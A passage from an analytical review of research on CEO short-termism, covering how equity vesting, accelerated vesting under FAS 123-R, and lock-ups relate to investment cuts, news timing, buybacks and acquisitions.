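Share prices rose an average of 2.5% relative to the market in the three trading days around positive guidance. Chief executives who sold stock in quarters with both vesting and positive guidance did 67% of their selling within 20 trading days after the guidance, compared with 43% if they had spread their sales evenly. They sold at the higher price whether or not they timed the guidance to benefit themselves. The selling pattern does not show that they did, because firms issued 80% of their guidance together with earnings announcements, and many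 firms let insiders trade only in a short window afterwards.

The researchers estimate the typical benefit at about $24,000, which is 2.5% of the $958,000 of shares that executives sold on average in the 20 days after positive guidance. They point out that executives have taken legal risks for similar sums, for instance by backdating option grants. But most of those sales are unrelated to vesting, and a 2.5% price rise on the extra $140,000 of sales would be worth only $3,500. If money from share sales is the motive, the effect probably comes from a minority of executives who sell far more than the average.

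The paper's evidence on earnings announcements is weaker than its text suggests. It reports that a one-standard-deviation rise in vesting equity made a firm 4 percentage points more likely to beat the analyst consensus by a cent or less, compared with an average likelihood of 11.1%. The accompanying estimates imply an increase of only about 0.3 points. The 4-point figure would be right only if a standard deviation of vesting equity were about $27 million.

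That result was also significant only at the 10% level. The researchers found no significant link between vesting equity and beating the consensus by more than a cent, and they infer from this contrast that executives raise expectations as far as they safely can. But the two estimates are almost the same size and fall just on either side of the 10% threshold. However, firms were more likely overall to meet or beat the consensus when more equity vested.

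It is unclear whether investors see through the higher earnings. In the 2014 draft, Edmans and colleagues found that when a firm beat expectations, its share price rose less if its chief executive had a lot of equity vesting. This fits Stein's model, in which, as Lewellen put it for the Tuck School of Business, "the CEO knows that the market knows". The final paper omits this test. Later research on buybacks and acquisitions by Edmans, Fang and another co-author suggests instead that investors overlook vesting schedules.

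### Did boards plan it this way?

Edmans and colleagues tested whether boards schedule vesting for quarters with few good projects by keeping only equity granted at least two years before the end of the quarter. They also dropped grants from before 2006, so the test covers only equity that vested from 2008 onwards. Investment growth was still lower on all five measures, though the result for net investment was significant only at the 10% level.

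One number in this test is probably a misprint. The estimate for R&D is more than three times the estimate for R&D and capital expenditure combined, even though capital expenditure also fell. The combined estimates look more reliable.

Boards that wanted equity to vest at the end of an investment cycle would presumably use cliff vesting, where the whole grant vests at once. But the 2014 draft cites research showing that 55% of options granted between 1997 and 2008 vested in equal instalments. This makes deliberate timing less likely, because investment opportunities probably don't shrink on every anniversary of a grant.

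The rise in analysts' forecasts during the quarter is some further evidence that boards could not foresee a drop in investment years ahead. If they could, analysts should have known about it by the start of the quarter and had no reason to raise their forecasts. This is a weaker argument, since directors know more about a firm's plans than analysts do.

A less deliberate kind of timing is harder to rule out. A retailer that always holds back spending early in the year and always grants stock in February would have low investment growth whenever equity vested, even if its chief executive ignored the share price. The regression removes seasonal patterns that all firms share, but not those peculiar to one firm. These firm-specific patterns would bias the overall estimate only if firms tended to grant stock in the quarters when they normally slow investment. Comparing each firm's first quarter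 only with its first quarters in other years would help settle the matter.

Ladika and Sautner (2019), in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, found that chief executives also cut investment after an accounting change led firms to vest options ahead of schedule.

### Waste or worthwhile projects

Edmans and colleagues tested the efficiency hypothesis by looking for other improvements. An executive trying to make the firm more efficient would probably also raise sales or trim other costs. They found no significant change in sales growth, in the cost of goods sold as a share of sales, or in operating expenses as a share of sales.

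This counts only slightly against the efficiency hypothesis, because the test could easily miss modest savings. The ratio of operating expenses to sales varies widely from quarter to quarter (its change has a standard deviation of 38 percentage points). The test doesn't even detect the research cuts, which should have lowered operating expenses a little, since those normally include research.

The researchers also looked at whether investment recovered. A manager who had postponed a good project would want to restart it after selling the shares, but one who had ended a bad project would have less reason to. The combined measure of R&D and net investment was flat in the first quarter after vesting, then recovered about 75% of the original fall in the second. R&D fell further in the first quarter after vesting and did not recover until the third, when it regained about two thirds of what it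 had lost.

The recovery suggests that many of the cuts only delayed investment, but it does not show that the delayed projects were good. A manager who normally invests too much might well return to wasteful projects once the pressure to raise the share price eased. A seasonal pattern in spending would also produce a recovery.

Comparing different kinds of firm and executive is more informative. The researchers split the sample in half in several ways and estimated the effect in each half. The table shows the annualised fall in R&D plus net investment, as a share of assets, when vesting equity rises by one standard deviation, measured across the whole sample. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least this large between the two halves if the true effect were the same in both.

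| Sample split by | Lower half | Upper half | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share owned by institutions | 0.41% | 0.06% | 2% |
| Share owned by investors with at least 1% each | 0.34% | 0.03% | 3% |
| Number of investors with at least 1% each | 0.43% | 0.02% | under 1% |
| Age of the chief executive | 0.01% | 0.37% | 1% |
| Age of the firm | 0.03% | 0.29% | 9% |
| Size of the firm | 0.04% | 0.16% | 38% |

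The cuts were concentrated in firms with few large shareholders, as the myopia explanation predicts. Investors with large stakes have more reason to study a company's long-run value, so a boost to current earnings should be less likely to fool them. *The impact of managerial myopia on cybersecurity* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that myopia was more strongly associated with data breaches at firms with few large institutional shareholders, and at firms where executives had greater short-term equity incentives.

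However, the efficiency hypothesis can also explain the ownership result. If large shareholders already prevent waste, the CEO has little waste left to cut when equity vests. At a firm without such shareholders, vesting may be one of the CEO's few reasons to be frugal.

The cuts came almost entirely from older chief executives, which is harder to explain this way. Younger executives have longer careers ahead and more to lose if a cut later damages their reputation, so they should avoid harmful cuts but not beneficial ones. But the difference between older and younger executives was much smaller, and no longer significant, when the researchers measured equipment spending by capital expenditure instead of net investment.

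The cuts are larger at older firms. This is evidence against boards deliberately timing the vesting, since such timing should matter most at young firms with many investment opportunities. It doesn't show whether the cuts are myopic or efficient, because older firms may have fewer good projects to lose or more waste to remove.

A CEO's short horizon can also be useful when the rest of the company already has one. *Understanding CEO-Employee compensation dynamics* (2026) describes a computer simulation in which department heads had short-term incentives. The simulated firm performed better near the end of the CEO's tenure, when the CEO's horizon shortened to match theirs. The simulation does not test real companies.

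Together, the splits by ownership and executive age make myopia more likely but don't prove it. In *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives*, Edmans, Fang and Huang (2018), two of whom worked on the earlier study, call its tests suggestive of myopia but accept that nobody can know whether the abandoned investments would have created value. Later share prices can't resolve this, because many other decisions affect them and firms don't announce the date of an investment cut. The 2018 study therefore examines buybacks and acquisitions instead.

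### What a comparison within firms leaves out

The study can detect only myopia that varies over time. Imagine two firms that would each invest $20 million a quarter if their chief executives ignored the share price. At the first, all the equity vests in the first quarter of each year, and the executive cuts investment to $19 million then, a loss of $1 million a year. At the second, equity vests evenly through the year, and the executive invests $18 million every quarter, a loss of $8 million a year. The regression would detect the first firm's cut but none of the second's, because subtracting each firm's average removes anything that stays constant.

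The $1.8 million estimate therefore doesn't measure the total investment that firms lose to short-termism. That total could be much larger if executives are always under pressure to raise the share price, or close to zero if most of the cuts around vesting are short delays.

The study also does not show that paying executives in equity reduces investment, since it compares quarters in which more or less equity vests at firms that already pay this way. The alternative to equity is often a cash bonus, which may be worse for long-term investment. Schymik, Meier and colleagues (2025) found in *Capital (Mis)allocation, Incentives and Productivity* that firms moved capital towards less durable projects when cash bonuses grew relative to equity.

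Edmans and colleagues suggest that boards could extend vesting periods, possibly beyond retirement, and spread vesting evenly across the four quarters. Even vesting would reduce how much an executive can sell at once, so the executive would gain less from a cut whose effect on the share price fades within a quarter. It would do less to discourage a cut that keeps the price up for a year, because the executive would gain on all four sales. It would also remove much of the variation in vesting between quarters that the study relies on, making it harder for researchers to tell whether the change had worked.

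The findings may not carry over to other periods or industries. The sample ends in 2010 and covers a financial crisis, and none of the later studies discussed here repeats the investment test on more recent data. Banks, which the sample excludes, may respond to vesting differently. *When myopic managers must mark to market* (2024) found that banks were more prone to feedback trading, in which investors buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, when their chief executives could cash out equity sooner.

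## Natural experiments that changed when equity vests

When an outside event moves the vesting date, researchers can be more confident that vesting itself causes investment cuts. Economists call such an event a natural experiment if it changes one factor for some firms and not others almost at random. The US accounting rule FAS 123-R came close to this in 2005. It prompted hundreds of firms to accelerate vesting, letting options vest at once instead of over several years, and each firm's deadline depended on the month its financial year ended.

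Ladika and Sautner found that the median firm that accelerated vesting cut investment by $14 million as a result. That is far more than the $1.8 million a year that Edmans and colleagues linked to a large block of scheduled vesting. The size of the drop in investment is less certain than the fact that it occurred.

### Why firms removed vesting periods

Under rules dating from 1972, the cost of an option in a company's accounts was the share price on the grant date minus the exercise price. Companies usually set the two prices equal, so they recorded no cost. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US accounting rules, tried to change this in 1993. More than 4,000 Silicon Valley employees rallied against the plan, the Senate passed a resolution opposing it, and the board settled for letting companies report the cost in a footnote. Enron's collapse and other scandals weakened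 the opposition, and the board adopted the change as FAS 123-R in December 2004.

The new rule made companies estimate what their options were worth when granted (their fair value) and record that amount as an expense over the vesting period. It also covered options granted years earlier that had not yet vested. But the board had decided in October 2004, by four votes to three, that a company could avoid the expense on these older options by making them vest before the rule took effect.

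Suppose a company has 1 million unvested options with an exercise price of $20, and $2.5 million of their fair value is still to be recorded as an expense. If the share price is $15, the company can let them all vest early and record nothing. If the price is $21, it must record the $1 gap on each option, for a total of $1 million, which is still $1.5 million less than it would otherwise record. At $25 the total is $5 million, so accelerating the options would increase the expense. Most companies therefore accelerated options that were "underwater", meaning that the exercise price was above the share price.

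Companies were open about their motive. The hospital operator HCA avoided an $83 million fall in net income this way. Its spokesperson said that "the whole idea behind the move was absolutely to not recognize an expense" (quoted in a draft of *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2015). The expense would have had little effect on cash, so avoiding it mainly helped reported income.

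Estimates of those savings vary. Balsam, Reitenga and Yin (2008), in *Option Acceleration in Response to SFAS No. 123(R)*, counted 958 companies that had accelerated by the end of February 2006 and put the average saving at $11.3 million before tax. NCEO (2006), an employee-ownership organisation, reported an analyst's figures of 887 companies and about $6 billion in total savings, or $6.8 million per company.

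### How the deadline separated similar firms

In April 2005 the US markets regulator delayed the rule until each firm's first financial year starting after 15 June 2005. A firm whose year ended on 30 June had to comply from July 2005, while one whose year ended on 31 May had until June 2006. Most firms had chosen their financial years long before, for reasons unrelated to option accounting.

Ladika and Sautner compare firms whose financial years end between June and December with firms whose years end between January and May. The first group had to accelerate vesting by the end of 2005 to avoid the expense, while the second could wait until 2006. Most financial years end in December, so many firms in the first group had a deadline only one month before that of firms whose year ends in January, which weakens the comparison.

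In a 2014 draft, Ladika and Sautner began with 6,033 firms listed on the New York Stock Exchange or NASDAQ. They dropped firms that already recorded options at fair value or had recently changed their financial year, along with 42 that accelerated vesting but barred employees from selling the shares until the original vesting date. Of the 5,373 firms left, 549 accelerated vesting in 2005, including 10.7% of the late group and 6% of the early group.

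The researchers first estimated how much the financial year-end changed the fraction of its options that a firm accelerated, and then tested whether investment fell as this predicted fraction rose. A board's own reasons for accelerating should not affect the result, because the prediction uses the deadline and not the board's decision.

This works only if the two groups would otherwise have invested similar amounts in 2005. They invested similar amounts in 2003, and the researchers found no effect when they applied the same method to investment in 2002 and 2003. The result for 2005 also held when they kept only firms whose fiscal years end between March and August, which differ less in debt and cash flow.

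### Investment, earnings and share sales

In the published study, accelerated vesting cut the incentives chief executives got from unvested equity by 78%, removing much of their tie to the long-run share price. The 2014 draft found that boards did not make up for this with larger or slower-vesting grants over the next year.

The estimated cut in investment grew considerably between versions of the study. The table shows how a one-standard-deviation increase in acceleration affects the investment rate, which the 2014 draft defines as spending divided by total assets.

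| Version | Spending measured | Fall in investment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 draft | Capital expenditure | 0.006 |
| 2014 draft | R&D | 0.011 (not significant) |
| 2014 draft | Capital expenditure plus R&D | 0.017 |
| 2016 version | Capital expenditure plus R&D | 0.05 |
| Published study | Total investment | 0.052 |

A widely quoted figure of 41% comes from the 2016 version. *Do top executives behave myopically?* (Sautner, 2016) reported that the fall of 0.05 was 41% of the average investment rate before the rule, which implies an average of about 0.12. *What Do Financial Economists Know About Short Termism?* (Sautner) describes the published study's fall of 0.052 as 24% of a standard deviation. The two falls are nearly the same size, but the first percentage is relative to the average investment rate and the second to a standard deviation.

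In both versions, the fall equals $14 million at the median accelerating firm. If the rate is still a share of assets, that firm has assets of about $270 million to $280 million. The median accelerating firm in the 2014 draft had assets of $499 million and cut its capital expenditure by only $3 million. Some of the difference may arise because the samples include different firms, since many firms do not report R&D.

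After the cuts, firms that accelerated vesting reported higher earnings, beat analysts' forecasts more often and saw their share prices rise for a time. Unless the earnings measure excludes option costs, part of the increase in earnings came from avoiding the option expense rather than from lower investment. Chief executives exercised 65% more options over the next year and sold most of the shares they received. The 2016 version of the paper reported a threefold increase and the 2014 version a sixfold one, but in all versions executives sold after the investment cuts, as Stein's model predicts.

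### Why the estimate is so much larger than for scheduled vesting

The published estimate, as a share of assets, is about 25 times the effect that Edmans and colleagues found. One reason is that acceleration released most of the blocks of equity together, whereas scheduled vesting usually releases one at a time. Companies also accelerated options for staff at all levels, so other people with control over spending could sell sooner.

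The two studies also measure investment over different periods. Edmans and colleagues look at quarterly changes, and much of the fall they found soon reversed. Ladika and Sautner look at spending over a whole year, so their measure includes the full amount of a cut that lasts from January to December.

The method can also inflate the estimate. In the 2014 draft, the late group accelerated only about 2.5 percentage points more of its options than the early group, because most firms in both groups accelerated nothing. The researchers therefore had to scale up a small difference between the groups to estimate the effect on firms that did accelerate, which accelerated 26.5% of their options on average. If something unrelated had lowered the late group's capital expenditure by 0.1% of assets, the method would have shown a cut of about 1% of assets at a typical accelerating firm.

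Scaled up in this way, the 2014 estimate implies that a typical accelerating firm cut capital expenditure by 7.5% of its assets, or about $37 million for a firm with $499 million of assets. That cut is about 1.5 times the standard deviation of capital expenditure across firms. The draft's figure of $3 million is lower because it is the effect of a much smaller rise in acceleration, 2 percentage points.

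The result also depends heavily on the two-step method. A plain comparison in the 2014 draft showed no sign that firms invested less after accelerating vesting. Ladika and Sautner argue that fast-growing firms both invest more and pay more in options, which would hide the effect of acceleration. This is plausible, but it means readers have to trust the year-end comparison to believe there was any cut.

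### Which firms chose to accelerate

*Accelerated Vesting of Employee Stock Options in Anticipation of FAS 123-R* (Choudhary, Rajgopal and Venkatachalam, 2006) compared 355 firms that accelerated vesting with 665 that did not. Firms were more likely to accelerate if they stood to avoid a larger expense and if their top five officers held a greater share of the options. They were less likely to if they had more large shareholders or more pension funds among their owners.

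These are reasons to distrust a simple comparison. A firm with weak oversight might let its managers both vest early and cut research to meet an earnings target, without the first causing the second. Choudhary and colleagues found little evidence that firms accelerated vesting for either of two more innocent reasons, to raise cash from option exercises or to lift morale after the share price had done poorly.

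Ladika and Sautner reply that weak oversight is unrelated to the month in which a firm's financial year ends. If the late and early groups contain similar proportions of badly run firms, oversight cannot explain why the late group cut investment in 2005. However, the estimate applies only to firms whose decision to accelerate vesting depended on the deadline, and not to firms that would never have accelerated it, perhaps because their boards thought short-term incentives too dangerous. Sautner (2023), in *An Overview of the Evidence on Corporate Short-Termism*, describes the same limit in most research in this field, which shows that short-termism occurs under certain circumstances.

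The deadline could also have affected investment through accounting. Late firms that did not accelerate had to start recording an expense for their options sooner, and their managers may have cut other spending to protect earnings. In the year-end comparison, those cuts would look like an effect of vesting. Tests on 2002 and 2003 cannot detect this problem because the rule did not yet exist. The problem is probably limited in the 2005 results, since firms whose fiscal years end in December recorded no such expense until 2006.

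Wang studied the same rule in *CEO compensation incentives and playing it safe* and found no significant change in how much affected firms invested. The firms did reduce their total risk by 8%, partly by closing riskier lines of business. Wang focused on the loss of option pay, which had encouraged executives to take risks, so the finding does not directly contradict Ladika and Sautner. It also shows that the rule changed more about executive pay than the vesting date.

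### Whether the cuts did harm

Studies disagree on how investors first reacted to accelerated vesting. Choudhary and colleagues found that share prices fell by an average of 0.98% relative to the market over the five days around the announcement, and by more where top officers held a larger share of the options. Balsam and colleagues, using a larger sample and a three-day window, found a rise of about 0.5%. Investors were also weighing the accounting benefit and the possible loss of staff, so neither result isolates their view of any risk to investment.

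In the 2014 draft, the cuts in capital expenditure appeared only in industries with little competition, and mainly at firms that few analysts followed. Ladika and Sautner read this as evidence of myopia, because competitors quickly punish a firm that neglects its business and analysts make a harmful cut harder to hide. A firm with few competitors may also have more waste to remove, but the researchers found no sign that the less closely watched firms had been investing more before the rule, as they probably would have if they had been wasting money. The cuts did not differ significantly with the strength of a firm's takeover defences or the independence of its board.

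The draft also found that the shares of accelerating firms rose in early 2006 and then fell, ending 2007 about 14% below the level predicted from their risk. The pattern fits the theory, but cuts in investment cannot explain much of the fall. The average accelerating firm in the 2015 draft by Jochem and colleagues had a market value of $2.2 billion, and 14% of that is about $300 million. This test also compares accelerating firms with the whole market and does not use the deadline, so the result may reflect weaker firms choosing to accelerate.

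### Whether departing chief executives explain the cuts

Acceleration also left executives with less unvested equity to forfeit if they resigned. Angela Ahrendts, then chief executive of the fashion company Burberry, announced in 2013 that she would move to Apple, but she stayed for almost another year, until an £8 million grant vested. FAS 123-R led hundreds of firms to remove this reason to wait.

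The published version of *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (2018) found that voluntary departures by chief executives rose from 5% to 21% after accelerated vesting let them keep 33% more of their options when they left. The 2015 draft reported a rise from 6% to 19% for a one-standard-deviation increase in acceleration. It also found that departures among top executives as a whole rose from 8% to 16%. Sautner's 2016 account gives a simpler figure, with voluntary departures rising from 6.9% to 11% at firms that accelerated vesting.

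Turnover rose first at firms that had to comply in 2005. It then fell back at those firms and jumped at firms that complied a year later. This timing makes an unrelated cause unlikely, because such a cause would have to affect the two groups in the same order. Turnover also rose among chief executives who were young, newly appointed or performing very well, so retirements and disguised dismissals are unlikely explanations. It did not rise among outside directors, who held little unvested equity.

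These departures could have reduced investment even if nobody cared about the share price. A chief executive who plans to leave may hold off on new projects, and a successor may pause spending to review it.

However, departures are too rare to explain the whole cut. The published estimate implies 16 extra departures for every 100 firms. Even if each of those 16 firms had stopped investing, average investment across the 100 would have fallen by 16%, well short of the 41% in the 2016 version of the investment study. The calculation is rough because the two studies use different samples. It also counts only executives who left, and others may have delayed projects while looking for another job.

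Departures can also be part of the myopia explanation, because an executive who leaves soon after a harmful cut avoids both the blame and the fall in the share price. Ladika and Sautner report that the typical departing chief executive was in their mid-50s, and that many went on to sit on boards or work in private equity. A later fall in their old firm's earnings may have done these executives little harm.

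In Laux's model, the fear of losing unvested equity can make an executive chase early results. Accelerated vesting removed that fear, which should have encouraged long-term investment, but Ladika and Sautner found that such investment fell. The freedom to sell apparently mattered more at these firms. The 42 firms that barred sales until the original vesting date would be a useful comparison, because their executives could no longer lose the options by leaving but still could not cash them in. If investment did not fall at those firms but fell at the others, the freedom to sell would be the likely cause, although 42 firms may be too few to tell.

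In the 2015 draft, Jochem and colleagues found that an accelerating firm lost 1.5% of its market value, or about $32 million, around the announcement that its chief executive was leaving voluntarily. Firms that lost an executive then raised the pay of those who stayed by 14%, relative to accelerating firms that lost nobody. Boards may still have thought the risk worth taking. The expected loss from departures averaged about $5 million across all accelerating firms, while missing analysts' forecasts could have cost a firm more than $20 million.

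### When pay becomes longer-term

Shareholder votes provide evidence on the opposite change. Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a long-term orientation create value?*, studied proposals asking companies to pay executives in more long-term forms, such as restricted stock, restricted options and long-term incentive plans. Companies whose shareholders favour such pay probably differ from others in many ways, so they compared proposals that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed. A company where 50.5% of votes were in favour is likely to resemble one where 49.5% were, so the outcome of such a close vote is nearly random.

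Share prices rose at companies where the proposals passed, and operating profits increased after two years. These companies also spent more on R&D and put more into relations with stakeholders such as employees and customers. The rise in profits is evidence against the view that short horizons mainly stopped managers from wasting money, because longer horizons should then have made the companies less profitable.

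The study tests vesting less directly than the accounting rule does, because a long-term incentive plan can change an executive's performance targets as well as when the equity vests. Shareholder proposals in the US are also usually advisory, and a board that loses a vote may change other things to placate its investors. The comparison applies only to companies whose shareholders were almost evenly divided, so it cannot show what would happen if every company had to adopt longer-term executive pay.

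Under Britain's 2018 corporate governance code, listed companies should keep executives from selling long-term share awards until at least five years after the grant. This can include both a vesting period and a holding period, such as three years of vesting followed by two in which the executive owns the shares but cannot sell them. The code took effect for financial years starting in 2019, and companies can depart from it if they explain why.

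A holding period delays the sale of shares, but an executive who is dismissed does not necessarily lose them. Laux recommends a similar arrangement, so the British change could help separate the effect of being unable to sell from the effect of fearing forfeiture. But the change is harder to study than FAS 123-R. The code applied to companies at nearly the same time, so there is no obvious comparison group of similar British companies. Some companies had already adopted five-year terms, and the others were free to refuse. The pandemic then disrupted investment in 2020, as the new awards were beginning to build up.

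## News, buybacks and acquisitions around vesting and sale dates

Investment figures cannot show whether the projects abandoned around vesting were worth keeping, so researchers have turned to news releases, share buybacks and acquisitions, which are easier to date and judge. If a chief executive uses one of these to raise the share price before selling, the shares should later perform poorly.

US firms release 20% more of the news whose timing they control in months when vesting leads the chief executive to sell shares. They also buy back shares and announce acquisitions slightly more often when more equity vests, and their shares then do slightly worse for about two years. Together these findings fit myopia better than the efficiency hypothesis, but the effects on returns are small and have other possible explanations. A study for the British government found no sign that companies abuse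 buybacks, but it tested earnings targets, not vesting.

### Good news in vesting months

A company can lift its share price at almost no cost by timing its announcements. *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues, 2018) compared vesting schedules with 337,547 announcements that US firms issued between 2002 and 2011, excluding press coverage.

The researchers treated news as discretionary if the chief executive could probably choose when to release it, as with conferences, new products, new clients and special dividends. They classed earnings announcements and annual meetings as non-discretionary because firms have little freedom to move them to another month.

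As in the investment study, the researchers used vesting to predict when a chief executive would sell, which filters out sales prompted by good news. Firms released 0.57 more discretionary news items in months when vesting led to a sale (the average was 2.79 a month). The amount of non-discretionary news did not change. The researchers also scored each item's tone by counting positive and negative words in its summary, and found that only positive news increased.

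Firms released less discretionary news than usual in the months just before and after vesting. This suggests that executives mostly moved announcements they would have made anyway.

The 20% figure overstates how much news changes in a typical vesting month, because many chief executives do not sell. Vesting raises the chance of a sale by 11 percentage points, so the average vesting month brings about 0.06 extra announcements, or one every 16 vesting months. Norli (2014) estimated one every 20 in *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months*, a conference discussion of an early draft with the same title.

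As with investment, the rise in news could come from a firm's seasonal habits that happen to coincide with vesting. The researchers repeated the analysis as if equity had vested six months later than it did, and found no effect. This does not rule out a seasonal explanation, because news that rises in the same month every year would not necessarily rise six months later. A better test uses months in which the only equity to vest was options with an exercise price at least 5% above the share price. Executives had no reason to exercise those options and sell the shares, and discretionary news did not increase significantly in those months.

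### How prices and sales responded

Share prices rose after discretionary news in vesting months, then lost some of the gain. The table shows the average rise relative to the market.

| Days from the announcement | Vesting months | Other months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31% | 0.16% |
| 16 | 0.40% | 0.29% |
| 31 | 0.25% | 0.19% |

Edmans and colleagues attribute the temporary part of the rise to attention, since small investors tend to buy shares they have just heard about. The 16-day figure differs between versions of the research. NBER's *CEOs Often Time News Releases to Boost Value of Stock Grants*, which summarizes an early draft, gives 0.28%.

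News also makes it easier to sell a large block of shares without pushing the price down. Over the two days starting with an announcement in a vesting month, daily trading exceeded its normal level by 0.45% of the firm's shares, about ten times a chief executive's typical sale. Half of chief executives' first sales after such an announcement came within five trading days.

Investors reacted more strongly to good news in vesting months, though they should have been more sceptical of it if they had known about the vesting. They also did not react less to news from chief executives who had released unusually large amounts of news in earlier vesting months. One likely reason is that vesting schedules are hard to find, because companies disclose much of the detail in footnotes to regulatory filings.

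The researchers estimate that a chief executive could gain $21,040 a year, or 0.40% of the $5.26 million of equity that vests in an average year, assuming one extra announcement in every vesting month. With 0.57 of an extra announcement, as they found for executives who sell because their equity vests, the gain would be about $12,000.

The harm to the company is probably small too, since a firm that announces a new client three weeks late still has the client. The delay hurts people who sold their shares before the good news came out, and perhaps suppliers or employees who made decisions without it. The study is therefore good evidence that executives care about the share price when their equity vests, but it does not show that they would give up long-run value to raise it.

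### Lock-ups and shared sale dates

When a newly listed company's lock-up ends, founders, executives, staff and early investors can often all start selling on the same day, so the company may have even more reason to time its news. They would all gain if it saved good news for the weeks before that day or held back bad news until afterwards. At an ordinary vesting date, a director with nothing to sell has less reason to go along with the delay.

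However, investors can read a lock-up's end date in the prospectus but have to piece together a vesting schedule, so they should be more suspicious of good news just before a lock-up ends than just before shares vest. Companies may still release such news because, as in Stein's model, investors who expect every company to put out cheerful news before insiders sell may assume that a silent company has none.

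Edmans and colleagues studied vesting months, not lock-ups, so this is a prediction from their findings. It would be hard to test by comparing the same company at different times, because equity vests many times but the main lock-up after a listing ends only once. Most lock-ups also last about six months, so their effects are hard to separate from whatever else tends to happen six months after listing. The recent move away from the 180-day convention should help, since companies will reach their sale dates at different times after listing.

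### More buybacks and acquisitions when equity vests

A buyback can cost the remaining shareholders money if the company pays too much. Suppose a company has 10 million shares worth $40 each and buys back 1 million of them at $50. It has spent $50 million on shares worth $40 million. The sellers gain $10 million, and the owners of the other 9 million shares lose that amount, or about $1.11 a share.

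Later returns are more informative about buybacks than about investment cuts, because if the share price falls after a buyback, the company would have done better to wait, whatever caused the fall. Returns are weaker evidence about acquisitions than about buybacks, because researchers assume that a takeover is important enough to account for much of what happens to the buyer's shares afterwards.

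Edmans and colleagues collected data on monthly buybacks by hand from US firms' filings for 2006 to 2015. They also recorded acquisitions worth at least $5 million. The table shows how often firms took each action, and how much more often they did so when vesting equity was one standard deviation higher.

| Action | Share of months | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Any buyback | 24.5% | 1.2 |
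| Buyback of more than 0.1% of the firm's market value | 14.1% | 1.2 |
| Announcement of an acquisition | 5.7% | 0.2 |

Spending on buybacks rose by about $0.5 million a month, or $6 million a year, at a firm of average market value ($5.5 billion). The paper compares this with the $1.8 million fall in yearly investment that the earlier study found. The comparison is misleading because the $1.8 million applies to a much smaller firm.

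The increase in buybacks was almost the same after the researchers adjusted for changes in research and capital spending, and it also appeared in quarters when investment did not fall. This suggests that companies were not simply spending money saved by cutting investment. Even if a board protects the research budget, the chief executive may still try to raise the share price in other ways.

The types of acquisitions firms announced are also consistent with a search for quick gains. When more equity vested, firms announced more all-cash deals, but not more deals paid for partly or wholly in shares. The buyer's shares rose by an average of 1.42% around the announcement of all-cash deals, compared with 0.45% for all-share deals.

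Chief executives often sold shares soon after announcing a buyback. Those with equity vesting that month sold an average of 0.008% of the firm's shares in the two days after the announcement, compared with 0.003% in the two days before. An executive who thinks the shares are cheap enough for the company to buy has little reason to sell their own. But limits on when executives can trade could be an innocent explanation for the timing.

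Edmans and colleagues give the example of Bazaarvoice, a software company that bought its rival PowerReviews in June 2012. Its share price rose above $20, and its officers and directors sold $90 million of stock. The US Department of Justice sued in January 2013 on competition grounds and forced Bazaarvoice to sell PowerReviews, and the shares fell below $7. Internal messages showed that executives had wanted to eliminate their main competitor. They could have foreseen the lawsuit, and they sold much of their stock at the higher price before it came.

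### Returns in the following years

Shares did worse after buybacks and acquisitions when more of the chief executive's equity vested in the same month. The table shows the change in the firm's return relative to the market for a one-standard-deviation rise in vesting equity. It includes figures from Edmans and colleagues' 2019 draft, which showed larger losses.

| Period and version | After buybacks | After acquisitions |
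|---|---|---|
| First year, 2019 draft | −1.11% | −0.79% |
| Second year, 2019 draft | −0.75% | −0.37% (not significant) |
| First year, final version | −0.44% | −0.25% |
| Second year, final version | −0.44% | −0.24% |

The two versions are not directly comparable because the draft measured vesting by quarter and the final version by month, so a standard deviation is a different amount of money in each. In the final version, returns were also 0.19% lower in the third year after a buyback, although this was significant only at the 10% level.

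The evidence on acquisitions is less consistent. The researchers compared returns over each of four years with those of the whole market, the firm's industry and firms with similar characteristics. All 12 estimates were negative, but only five were statistically significant.

Short-run returns moved the other way. In the draft, a one-standard-deviation rise in vesting equity was associated with an extra annualized return of 0.61% over the quarter of a buyback and the quarter before it. For acquisitions, the figure was 1.47%. In the final version, shares rose by an extra 0.12% in the month before a buyback. That rise suggests that these firms were not waiting for their shares to become cheap, although it came too early to be a reaction to the purchase itself.

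Losses were larger at firms in the top fifth for vesting equity. Their shares did 1% to 1.6% worse than those of similar firms in the second year after a buyback, and 1% to 1.5% worse in the second year after an acquisition. The ranges reflect different ways of defining the top fifth.

A lower return after a buyback overstates what the buyback cost shareholders, because the firm overpaid only for the shares it bought. Firms that bought back shares in a given month spent an average of 0.41% of their market value, or about $23 million at a firm worth $5.5 billion. If the shares then did 0.9% worse over two years, the firm overpaid by only about $200,000. That money went to the shareholders who sold, possibly including the chief executive, so it is a transfer rather than a loss of productive investment. The buyback would do more damage if the firm had given up a good project to pay for it.

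A bad acquisition can waste far more. When a company pays $100 million for another with only $60 million of identifiable assets, it records the other $40 million as goodwill. If it later decides the business is worth less, it must write down some of that goodwill, which often means it paid too much. A one-standard-deviation rise in vesting equity was associated with extra write-downs of 0.38% of the price paid over the next four years, compared with an average of 15.07%. Executives with vesting equity therefore seem to overpay slightly more than others, but most overpayment has other causes.

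Investors often fail to spot a bad deal when a company announces it, which gives an executive time to sell shares before the problems become clear. Bhattacharya and Jacobsen (2018), in *Can Deal Failure Be Predicted?*, found that the buyer's share price reaction only moderately predicted whether the buyer would later write down goodwill, and poorly predicted the size of the write-down.

### Other explanations for the low returns

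Low returns after a buyback count against the efficiency hypothesis. If vesting merely led executives to return spare cash or buy undervalued shares, later returns should be normal or better. Edmans and colleagues cite earlier research that found shares do well on average after a buyback, which makes weaker returns after heavy vesting more suspicious.

But the way researchers measure vesting equity could produce some of the pattern without any myopia. If 10,000 shares vest every year, they are worth $500,000 when the price is $50 and $800,000 when it is $80. If the price peaks at $80 and then falls, the largest vesting value will come just before the fall, whatever the executive does. Comparing each firm with its own average makes this problem worse, because a price above the firm's average for the whole period is likely to be followed by a fall.

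Edmans and colleagues reduce this risk by comparing each firm with others that had similar size, valuation and recent returns. They also recalculated the value of vesting options as if every exercise price equalled the current share price, and their conclusions held. Some risk remains because the dollar value of vesting shares still rises and falls with the share price.

The main regressions include only months in which a firm bought back shares or announced a deal, so they cannot show whether returns are also low after heavy vesting in months with neither. If returns were just as low in those months, the acquisitions would probably not be the cause.

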